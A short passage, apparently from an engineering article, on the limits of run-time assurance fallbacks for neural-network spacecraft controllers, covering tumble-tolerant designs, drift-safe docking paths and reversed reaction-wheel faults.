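One reply is to design the spacecraft so that a simple fallback works. InnoCube, for example, can tumble without harm. A docking mission could use approach paths on which the servicer drifts clear of the client if its thrusters stop. Both choices limit the design or the mission, but they leave the fallback with less to do.

Neither option helps with a fault that only the learned controller can handle, such as the sign faults in Shojaei's simulations. If the spacecraft also can't drift safely, RTA doesn't cover a reversed wheel, however well the network performs. ECSS expects that new verification methods will eventually let learned functions operate without a safety cage. Until a team can verify its network well enough to do that, it needs a second set of actuators or a fallback that can identify the reversal, or the manager has to accept the risk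 explicitly.
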